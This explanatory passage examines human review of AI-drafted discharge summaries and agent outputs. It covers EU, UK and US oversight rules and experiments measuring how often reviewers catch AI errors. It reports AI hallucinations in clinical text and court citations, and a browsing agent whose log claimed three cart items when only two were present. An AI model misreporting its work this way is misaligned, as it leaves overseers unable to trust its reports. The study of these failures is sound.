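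By the time a doctor reads the patient's leaflet, the pipeline has turned every earlier decision into clear instructions. If the leaflet wrongly tells the patient to keep taking the sleeping tablet, the name and dose are still correct, and nothing on the page suggests that step 2 answered the wrong question. If the leaflet omits the kidney test, nothing on the page shows that it is missing. To find either error, the doctor would have to go back to the record and work out what the leaflet should contain, which would use up much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

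*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) found that 47% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits left out relevant information, mostly from the physical examination or the history of the illness. False statements were most common in the plan for the patient's care. A doctor who checked only the plan would therefore review the section with the most false statements but miss most of the omissions. GPT-4 is an old model, so the rates may be lower now.

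Late approval also comes after the system has built on the error. In the failed agent runs, the median distance between the original error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. A person who checked the plan near the start could have prevented much of the work built on the error.

In the hospital, it would be better for the doctor to step in between steps 3 and 4, before the model writes the letter. The doctor would see a short list of diagnoses, changes to medicines with the reasons for them, tests and advice, and add anything missing. The doctor should be someone who treated the patient, because a colleague who knows only the record cannot add what was said in a conversation that nobody wrote down. The software has already checked most medicines and dates, so the doctor can concentrate on the reasons and the advice, where most of the remaining errors are.

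Someone still has to read the final letter. The sentences "She developed an irregular heartbeat. We stopped her ibuprofen" can mislead the family doctor about why the ibuprofen was stopped, even if the list before step 4 explained it correctly. But a reader who has already approved that list can look specifically for changes in meaning.

### What deployed systems do

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that build agents and a survey of developers of 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the surveyed systems, 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. If each step had a 1% error rate, a ten-step run would, by the product rule, have about a 90% chance of being free of errors. Teams often accept a less capable system to get this kind of control.

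The study also found that 74% of the systems depend mainly on human evaluation. This figure describes how teams judge whether a system works, so it does not show that a person reviews every output. According to the interviews, though, even systems for outside customers typically support experts, who make the final check. Many teams release an agent to their own employees first, because errors do less harm there and colleagues can watch it.

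Most of these systems leave time for review. In the survey, 66% of systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and only five of the 20 interviewed teams needed immediate responses. But 80% of respondents wanted higher productivity and only 12% wanted to reduce risk, so a review that uses up the time saved defeats the usual purpose of the system.

Pan and colleagues collected the data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks. They advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. Agents have become much more capable since then, and longer runs may now be more common. The survey also does not compare short runs with long ones, so it cannot show how much the ten-step limit contributes to safety.

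### Drafting and sign-off at Imperial College

Researchers at Imperial College London used 1,294 real hospital stays to test AI drafts for a system in which a doctor edits and signs each discharge summary. GPT-4o mini wrote summaries from the electronic records for about half the stays, and the other half kept the clinicians' original summaries. Twelve doctors who regularly write such summaries assessed them without knowing which were which. They were willing to sign 92% of the AI drafts with at most minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries.

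The AI drafts also seemed safer. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 26.2% of the AI drafts scored 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information in the clinical summary, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' versions. For the plan and requested actions, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%.

These results show the limits of relying on a doctor's signature. If 92% of the AI drafts were acceptable with minor changes at most, and 26.2% were potentially harmful, with a harm score of at least 3, then at least 18% were both acceptable and potentially harmful. The minor changes might have removed the danger, but in ordinary use the signing doctor has to notice that they are needed.

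The study supports using AI for the first draft, since the documents the AI drafts would replace were worse. It does not measure how well sign-off works, because the doctors assessed old cases and no patient's care depended on their decision. Half the stays lasted three days or less, and longer, more complicated cases may be harder.

Hospitals now use AI-drafted discharge summaries for current patients. In a pilot described in epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), doctors used AI text in the final note for 57% of 384 discharges, and missing details remained the main concern. EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* reports that NHS England has also introduced a drafting tool at two London hospital trusts. Before that rollout, senior doctors warned that a pilot at one of the trusts could lose clinically relevant information, according to *AI discharge summaries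 could lose critical patient data, doctors warn* (2026).

### The case against a person in every loop

Checking every summary takes a lot of time. Doctors in Carenzo and colleagues' pilot needed about ten minutes per case. At that rate, checking the hospital's 1,000 daily summaries would take 167 hours a day, the full working time of about 21 people. Even if they found all 15 remaining errors, each would take 11 hours of work to find. Summaries would also be delayed, and a patient who goes home without any instructions may be worse off than one whose leaflet has a small mistake.

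Human editing can also make a good draft worse. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports on a South Korean study in which six emergency doctors worked on notes for 50 patients. On a five-point scale for completeness, notes that doctors wrote themselves scored 4.03, unedited AI drafts 4.34 and AI drafts edited by doctors 4.23. The difference between the edited and unedited drafts is small, and some of the deleted details may have been unimportant, but the editing did not make the notes more complete.

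False assurance is harder to measure. When a doctor signs every leaflet, managers may see less need for automatic checks, and family doctors may trust the contents more than they should. If the doctor had only 30 seconds to review a leaflet and no access to the patient's record, the signature mainly determines who is blamed for any errors.

There is also evidence that human review can help. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small randomised trial with simulated patients, compared doctors working alone, AI working alone and doctors working with AI. Doctors with AI scored highest overall for discharge summaries, at 7.8 out of 10, while AI alone scored lowest on most measures of quality. A person who adds knowledge or judgement can therefore improve on an AI draft, though the trial does not show that this benefit would last through a long shift of similar cases.

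The best reply to the objection is to use people where they have something to add. Suppose a quarter of the hospital's summaries each raise one question that ward staff can answer in two minutes. Answering them all would take about eight hours a day instead of 167, and would provide facts that rereading could not recover. The hospital could use some of the time saved to check plans and audit finished letters, but it would still have to decide which cases need a fuller review.

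A reviewer cannot usefully oversee some actions, because they happen within seconds, nobody can undo them and the only evidence comes from the AI. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that oversight is sometimes beyond human ability. Appointing a supervisor would not make such an action safe, so the organisation would have to restrict what the system may do or not use it for the task.

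## What law and professional rules require of human reviewers

Hospitals and banks cannot always choose how people oversee their AI. Some laws require that a person be able to step in, and professional rules hold doctors and lawyers responsible for work that a machine drafted. The main examples come from the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### What the EU AI Act asks of an overseer

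The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as certain medical devices, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. That list includes judging whether people are creditworthy, so a bank's loan system would normally be high-risk. The hospital's system would be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs outside certification, but a tool that only drafts letters may not count as one.

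The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It must enable the people in charge of oversight to do five things:

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example for a loan officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour | Know that it was tested on few self-employed applicants, and notice if refusals double in a week |
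| Remain aware of automation bias | Know that a low score can make an ordinary bank statement look suspicious |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 20 means a 20% chance of default or a rank among applicants |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Grant the loan despite a low score |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt automatic refusals and keep the waiting applications on hold |

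The second duty is weaker than it looks because it requires awareness of automation bias, not a reduction in its effects. A bank could try to meet it with a training slide, whereas reducing the bias might mean hiding the score until the officer has read the file. Compliance is also hard to verify. A tester can press a stop button to see whether the system halts, but has no equally simple way to check whether an officer remains aware of the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address.

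Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their errors were independent, both would confirm 1% of false matches. But a blurred picture that misleads one reviewer may well mislead the other, and with a correlation of 0.25 between their errors, the formula used earlier for pairs of models gives about 3%.

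The two-person rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. It may therefore not apply where a false match could lead to an arrest or deportation.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend the system if it has reason to think that normal use presents a serious risk. The article sets no minimum time per case and no limit on how many cases one person may handle.

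### When these duties begin

Neither article applies yet. The EU planned to apply them to the uses in Annex III from August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the same dates.

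The high-risk rules will cover systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank that launches its loan system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore avoid the oversight duties indefinitely, which would give it a reason not to improve the system.

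The amendment also softened a general duty on staff training. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently, but now they must take measures to support that understanding. This does not replace the separate requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems.

### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

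In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for organisations to avoid these rules by having an employee confirm what the machine recommends. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

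The court held that the score could itself be the decision. It noted that the GDPR uses "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's ability to pay. It also relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. When a lender gives a score that much weight, producing the score already has a significant effect on the applicant.

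The court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it calculated the score. The bank might have to explain the calculation but would generally lack the information to do so. Treating the score as mere preparation would therefore let both companies circumvent the rule.

Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the ruling depended on a factual finding about how banks use the scores. The court set no percentage above which a score becomes a decision, and it did not examine how individual bank employees worked. Its reasoning still matters for any pipeline that ends with a person, because a human step at the end does not necessarily make an earlier automated step merely preparatory.

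A high rate of agreement does not prove that employees are rubber-stamping. Suppose a loan officer sees 300 applications with low scores and refuses 297. The scores may be very accurate, or the officer may be following them without much thought. The bank could check by giving other officers the same files without the scores. If they would approve 40 of the applications instead of three, the scores probably determined many of the first officer's decisions.

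More permissive provisions replaced Article 22 in UK law on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Article 22 banned solely automated decisions with some exceptions, whereas the new provisions allow them with safeguards. The provisions define a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so they still apply when a person merely signs off on the output.

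The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in *Meaningful human involvement* that for human review to count, the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. In 2019 the ICO was already advising that reviewers should weigh up recommendations rather than routinely apply them. Its fuller guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), went out for consultation in March and is still in draft.

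### Can the doctor check the recommendation?

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats clinical software as a medical device depends partly on whether a professional can review its recommendations. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives guidance on a 2016 law that excludes some software for supporting clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. One condition, which the law firm Hooper Lundy quotes in full, is that the software must be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software when diagnosing or treating a patient. The FDA can regulate software that does not meet this condition as a device.

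The FDA recommends meeting the condition by giving the clinician information that, according to a summary by the law firm Frier Levitt, includes the software's purpose, the patients it is for, the inputs it needs and a plain description of how its developers built and validated the algorithm. This helps a doctor judge the system in general, but a doctor deciding whether a particular woman should stop ibuprofen also needs to see the note about apixaban.

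The FDA issued the current version of the guidance on 29 January 2026, three weeks after the version it replaced. The FDA now considers time pressure when assessing whether a clinician can independently review the basis for the software's advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that, in the FDA's view, software intended for time-critical decisions might leave the clinician unable to do this. The guidance does not define "time-critical", and National Law Review notes that the term could cover many areas of health care. The FDA will also consider how far the software automates the task.

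Another change makes the exclusion easier to obtain. Software previously had to offer a list of treatments to stay outside the device rules. According to Hooper Lundy, the FDA will no longer enforce those rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, if it meets the other conditions. A list at least prompts the doctor to compare options, so being able to check the evidence matters more when the software gives only one.

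The FDA's test concerns what the software is intended to make possible, not whether doctors actually check its recommendations.

State medical boards license and discipline US doctors, and their national federation published a policy on AI in April 2024. The policy, quoted in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm that occurs. The federation accepts that a doctor may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but still expects the doctor to interpret the output and justify the resulting decision.

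Ashoo, a physician, divides checking an AI answer into three tasks. In the hospital, the doctor would first confirm that the note about ibuprofen exists and contains the words the system cites. The doctor would then interpret the note, for instance by working out whether the ward stopped the drug for a few days or for good. Finally, the doctor would decide whether the whole plan follows from the record and suits this patient. The first check is simple, but the last may require the doctor to redo much of the reasoning. The doctor can't reliably avoid this work by reading the model's own explanation, because it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

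### What lawyers must check

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, updated its guidance *Effective supervision* on 12 June 2026. The new version tells firms to consider what effective supervision of AI-assisted work looks like in practice. Firms must ensure that the outputs receive appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement. An authorised person, such as a solicitor, must keep ultimate responsibility for the service.

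The passage on AI is short and does not prescribe particular checks, but the guidance on supervising people gives a better idea of what the SRA expects. Supervisors may need some awareness of every file when the work is high-risk. For routine work they can look at a sample, which should include files that nobody asked them to check. The SRA also warns that a supervisor who oversees too many people may rely on formal processes instead of looking at the work.

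One of the SRA's fictional cases closely resembles a badly supervised AI pipeline. A law firm gives six paralegals a template for advising buyers on their leases. The property developer changes its standard lease, but nobody updates the template, and the paralegals don't know that they should also read the leases. Each paralegal could therefore follow the process correctly and still send out false advice. The partner in charge never samples the outgoing advice. The error continues for more than five years, and the firm receives a £15,000 fine.

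In August 2026 the SRA followed its guidance with a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026). The SRA had received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in the year to July, according to New Law Journal. In the notice, it tells solicitors to make sure that every case they cite in court is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and supports their argument. A search can establish whether a case exists, but someone has to read it to know whether it supports the argument.

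The best-known English judgment on the subject is *R (Ayinde) v Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In the first, a barrister in a housing dispute cited five court decisions that did not exist. In the second, a claim against a Qatari bank, a solicitor relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The lawyers had failed to check the cases against a reliable source before citing them in court.

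The solicitor and barrister in the first case faced an application to make them pay the costs they had wasted, and the court referred them to their regulators. The SRA concludes that relying on AI output is no defence. A lack of bad intent may not be a defence either. In *BCP v A Mother* (2026), a court found that an unregistered barrister had misled it with AI hallucinations, though not deliberately.

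### Do these rules blame the wrong person?

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that people near an automated system often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, in which a valve stuck open. A control room indicator showed that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Early accounts nevertheless put much of the blame on the operators.

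A doctor who signs a finished leaflet can be in a similar position. The leaflet is the pipeline's output, but the doctor may read it as a record of what the ward team decided. If the unrecorded aspirin harms the patient, the doctor will have signed a leaflet in which they could not have found the problem.

Ben Green (2022) makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He reviewed 41 policies and concluded that they require oversight that the evidence suggests people cannot reliably provide. Worse, having a human overseer can make a faulty system seem acceptable, leading an agency to adopt an algorithm it should have rejected. Green proposes that agencies first justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. Under his proposal, the public could then review that justification and approve or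 reject it.

The usual argument for naming a reviewer is that someone has to be answerable. If only the system is responsible, a patient has nobody to ask for an explanation, and no employee has a clear duty to stop a dangerous output. A named reviewer with real authority can refuse a leaflet the same day, whereas an institutional review may take months. This is a good argument, but it does not justify blaming the reviewer for every error.

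A fair test is whether the reviewer had the information, time and power to prevent the particular error. The lawyers in *Ayinde* clearly did, because they could have searched for the cases before the hearing, but a doctor who never learned about the aspirin did not. The medical boards' reference to "any harms" goes too far if it doesn't distinguish between these situations. It also leaves out the designers who chose the pipeline's steps and the managers who decided how many patients each doctor must handle.

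Elish's objection applies less to the AI Act, because the Act gives duties to the provider and the deployer instead of relying only on the overseer. The SRA's fictional lease case also ends with a fine for the firm rather than the paralegals. But Green's objection still applies to both, since an organisation could appoint competent people and give them authority, yet be unable to show that they find errors. This is a practical problem because reviewers in experiments have missed many AI errors.

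### What an organisation must be able to show

No single law described here requires all the records below, and not all of them apply to every organisation. Together, though, their tests point to what a regulator, a court or an injured patient could reasonably ask the hospital to produce:

| Question | Useful evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed it? | A named doctor, with training for this task and knowledge of the patient | "Checked by clinical staff" |
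| What could they see? | The source notes, the system's output and any warnings, as they appeared at the time | A summary written by the same model |
| How much time did they have? | The rota, the number of cases and the time set aside for review | A policy that tells doctors to check carefully |
| Could they refuse? | Written authority, a working way to stop the letter, and examples of refusals | A reject button that nobody has used |

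Some of this evidence has to exist before the system is used for its first patient. The SRA expects firms to be able to show which supervision arrangements they chose for each area of work, why they chose them, and how they make sure the supervision is effective, but it does not expect a record of every informal conversation. The hospital could similarly write down why a doctor approves the list of medicines and advice before the system writes the letter, what the doctor should compare the list with, and which problems the doctor must pass to someone else.

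If 20 doctors share the 1,000 daily summaries, each has 50 to review. At two minutes per summary, that takes an hour and 40 minutes a day. If the rota allows only 25 minutes, each summary gets 30 seconds, and the hospital cannot credibly claim that its doctors compare every one with the record.

The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which may not be long enough. A patient may discover much later that her leaflet was wrong, and by then the hospital may have changed the model or the prompts. The hospital should keep a record of the system version, the sources shown to the doctor and the doctor's changes for as long as someone could reasonably challenge the decision, within the limits of data-protection law.

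Records of refusals and corrections matter because reviewers can have formal authority to reject an output but be unable to use it in practice. If 15 in every 1,000 summaries are faulty, a doctor who approves 50 a day would see about 15 faulty ones in 20 working days. If the logs show that the doctor changed nothing in that period, the hospital should find out whether the doctor lacked the evidence, time or freedom to object.

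## How often reviewers catch AI errors

In experiments, reviewers have caught from about one in six AI errors to more than four in five. The share depends largely on the kind of error and on what the reviewer can compare the output with. The hospital needs a realistic figure because its doctors are the last people who can catch the 15 errors a day that the automatic checks miss.

### Errors in clinical text

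The lowest catch rate comes from a study of junior clinicians published in npj Digital Medicine in September 2026. The clinicians read medical information that GPT-4o had written for simulated patients and detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, Ashoo reports. About one in eight clinicians found none, and the group did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. At a 15.8% catch rate, the hospital's doctors would catch two or three of the 15 errors. Senior doctors might catch more, and the clinicians in the study might have read more carefully if real patients could have been harmed.

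*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial, posted on the preprint site medRxiv in October 2026, in which doctors treating real children caught one kind of AI error much more often than another. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to receive discharge documents either assembled from templates or drafted by a language model, and analysed 117 cases. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts. They removed 18 of 22 additions that the child's record did not support (82%), but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (27%).

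A doctor who has just examined a child will probably notice if an AI response mentions a symptom the child never had. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because the result is usually a real medical term that fits the context. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of African primary care, evaluators found hallucinations in 50 of 1,469 AI responses, and 14 of the 50 involved a misidentified drug or a wrongly expanded acronym. In one, the model expanded "FGC" to "female genital circumcision" when the clinician had meant "fair general condition".

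The paediatric trial took place in one department, and 22 errors of each kind are too few to estimate rates precisely. The errors that doctors missed seem to have done little damage, since raters found no seriously consequential discrepancies in the 117 final records. But only 58 of those records were AI-drafted, so the true rate of such discrepancies in AI-drafted records could be as high as about 5%.

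### Wrong advice and wrong diagnoses

A model's error can also change what a doctor concludes about the patient. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in NEJM AI in April 2026, describes a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

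Three assessors, who did not know which advice a physician had received, scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice included errors averaged 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group received sound advice on three of its six cases. If both groups did equally well on those three, the unadjusted gap in reasoning scores on the other three was about 23 points.

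However, the trial compared bad advice with good advice, so some of the gap may reflect the lack of good advice rather than harm from the errors. The trial also had no untrained group. It shows that errors in the advice could still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training, but not whether the training helped.

Experiments that include people working without AI can show whether wrong AI advice makes people less accurate than they would be alone or just fails to help them. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations gave no significant improvement over having none. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which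 correct advice helped a great deal, but wrong advice reduced accuracy below what people achieved without AI.

The effect is older than language models. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, includes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. A supposed AI system suggested how suspicious each image was, on a standard scale, and the suggestion was wrong for 12 of them. The radiologists chose the right category in the following shares of readings:

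| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right about twice as often as the others, but still less than half the time. This was a small experiment outside normal screening. A radiologist could also reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong category, so the right-hand column doesn't exactly measure how often radiologists caught the AI's errors.

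### People overseeing agents

Most of these studies measured only the result of a review. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also recorded what people did while checking. The 36 participants, all with at least basic Python skills, each completed six short tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it visibly failed an automatic test, and in two it passed the test but broke one of the written requirements (a silent defect). The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

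In one task, for example, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The records show where the other attempts stopped:

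| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required test alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Only six of the 43 failures happened because the participant did no extra checking. In 34, the participant never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, though in most of those cases they had made some effort to check. In 79% of the failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

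Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, but this does not prove that slower checking finds more defects, because fixing a defect also takes time.

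People had similar trouble with an agent that uses a web browser. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to work on several tasks with the agent. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though the participants could change the agent's plan or take over the browser. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to a shopping cart, when the cart contained only two of them.

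### Where AI help reduced errors

The best evidence for combining doctors and AI comes from a randomised trial in cardiology. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, gave nine general cardiologists the test results of 107 real patients who might have an inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one alone and one with AMIE, an experimental Google system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three specialists rated the assessments without knowing which had been made with AMIE.

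The specialists found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones. The specialists preferred the assisted assessment for 46.7% of patients and the unassisted one for 32.7%, and rated the rest as ties.

The cardiologists reported hallucinations in 8.4% of cases, and probably clinically significant ones in 6.5% of cases. In one case, AMIE described abnormal heart muscle tissue that was not in any imaging report, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist asked about it directly. This is evidence that doctors can catch hallucinations, but it does not give a catch rate, because the count excludes any that the cardiologists missed.

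The lower error rate also does not show that the cardiologists checked AMIE's assessments well. If those assessments had contained significant errors in 13.1% of cases and the cardiologists had accepted all of them, the final error rate would have been the same. The trial supports giving cardiologists such a system, but it provides much less evidence about how well they check it. The trial used old patient cases, so no treatment depended on the assessments.

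Emergency doctors in the South Korean study also wrote higher-rated notes with AI. JUCM reports that these notes scored 4.38 out of 5 for correctness and 4.17 for clinical usefulness, compared with 4.20 and 3.85 for notes written without it.

Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in a well-known 2024 meta-analysis, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite. The meta-analysis found that people working with AI did better, on average, than people without it, as in the cardiology trial. It may seem to conflict with the results above because it also found that the combination did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to fall short of the AI when the AI was more accurate.

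In a trial that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, only slightly more than the 74% scored by doctors without it. Both groups fell far short of GPT-4 alone, which scored 92%.

More recent trials have been more encouraging, at least when they compare people using AI with people working without it. Besides the cardiology trial, Sánchez reports the full results of a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 participants. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI. But finding a suspicious area in an image is a narrower task than checking a letter, and the AI was not a language model.

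### Why reviewers miss errors

Several mechanisms could explain these results, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

Automation bias is the best documented reason reviewers miss AI errors. In the studies of medical students and healthcare professionals, people were less accurate with a wrong suggestion than with no suggestion. Lack of knowledge cannot fully explain this, because people who could have reached the right answer moved away from it. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check, and showing them the system's reasons does not reliably help.

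Reviewers can become less vigilant after a run of good results. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment had checked an AI system's work at first but stopped once it seemed reliable. In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

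Participants' attention also recovered after the researchers showed them, three tasks in, how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of this, but one participant reported suspecting a trap and checking more thoroughly. The experiment lasted only six tasks, so it is weak evidence of how a doctor's attention would change over months of reading mostly accurate letters.

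Rare errors are harder to catch because a warning sign is more likely to be a false alarm when errors are rare. Suppose an odd phrase appears in half of all faulty letters and in 5% of sound ones. In an experiment where half the letters are faulty, a letter with an odd phrase has a 91% chance of being faulty, so a sensible reader would check it. In the hospital, 15 letters in 1,000 are faulty. About seven or eight of them contain an odd phrase, but so do about 49 sound letters, so a letter with an odd phrase has only a 13% chance of being faulty. A busy doctor who checks several such letters and finds nothing wrong may stop checking them.

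None of the experiments above tested this directly by varying how often errors occurred, but errors were far more common in them than in the hospital. In the Pakistani trial, the group given flawed recommendations received wrong ones in half of its cases, and the coding agent produced faulty code in four of six tasks. Catch rates from such experiments may therefore overstate how often reviewers catch errors in ordinary work.

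Fluent wording probably makes errors harder to notice too, though the evidence is indirect. Doctors in the paediatric trial missed most of the wrong abbreviations, which read naturally, but nobody compared the same error in smooth and clumsy wording. A convincing explanation of how the system worked can have a similar effect. Participants in the web-browsing studies who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by pointing to the reasonable steps the agent had taken. In the last of those studies, 12 people used a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

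A reviewer also needs evidence that did not come from the model. AMIE, which had no access to test dates, once concluded that two measurements of how well a patient's heart pumped contradicted each other, so one must be wrong. The cardiologist checked the chart and found that a treatment between the two tests explained the difference. Even an alert reviewer could hardly have found the mistake from AMIE's explanation alone. The same was true of the participant who believed the agent's log and did not look in the cart.

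### How a better model can lower the catch rate

Improvements to a system usually remove the easy errors first and leave reviewers with the hard ones, as the hospital's automatic checks do. Suppose its doctors catch 80% of errors in medicines, doses and dates, and 25% of errors in the reasons, advice and wording. These figures are invented but close to the two rates in the paediatric trial.

| Kind of error | Without automatic checks | Doctors catch | With automatic checks | Doctors catch |
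|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, doses and dates | 30 | 24.0 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Reasons, advice and wording | 19 | 4.8 | 12 | 3.0 |
| **Total** | **49** | **28.8 (59%)** | **15** | **5.4 (36%)** |

The doctors find each kind of error as often as before, but their overall catch rate falls from 59% to 36%. A better model would also lower the rate if it mainly stopped making mistakes with medicines and dates. If the doctors also trusted it more and checked less, the rate would fall further.

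Patients are still better off, because about ten errors a day remain instead of 20. Even if the doctors stopped reviewing, 15 would remain. But managers may continue to rely on the old catch rate and expect the doctors to find 59% of the 15 errors, leaving six, when about ten get through. If managers then let the system handle more dangerous cases because the review seemed to work well, patients could end up worse off.

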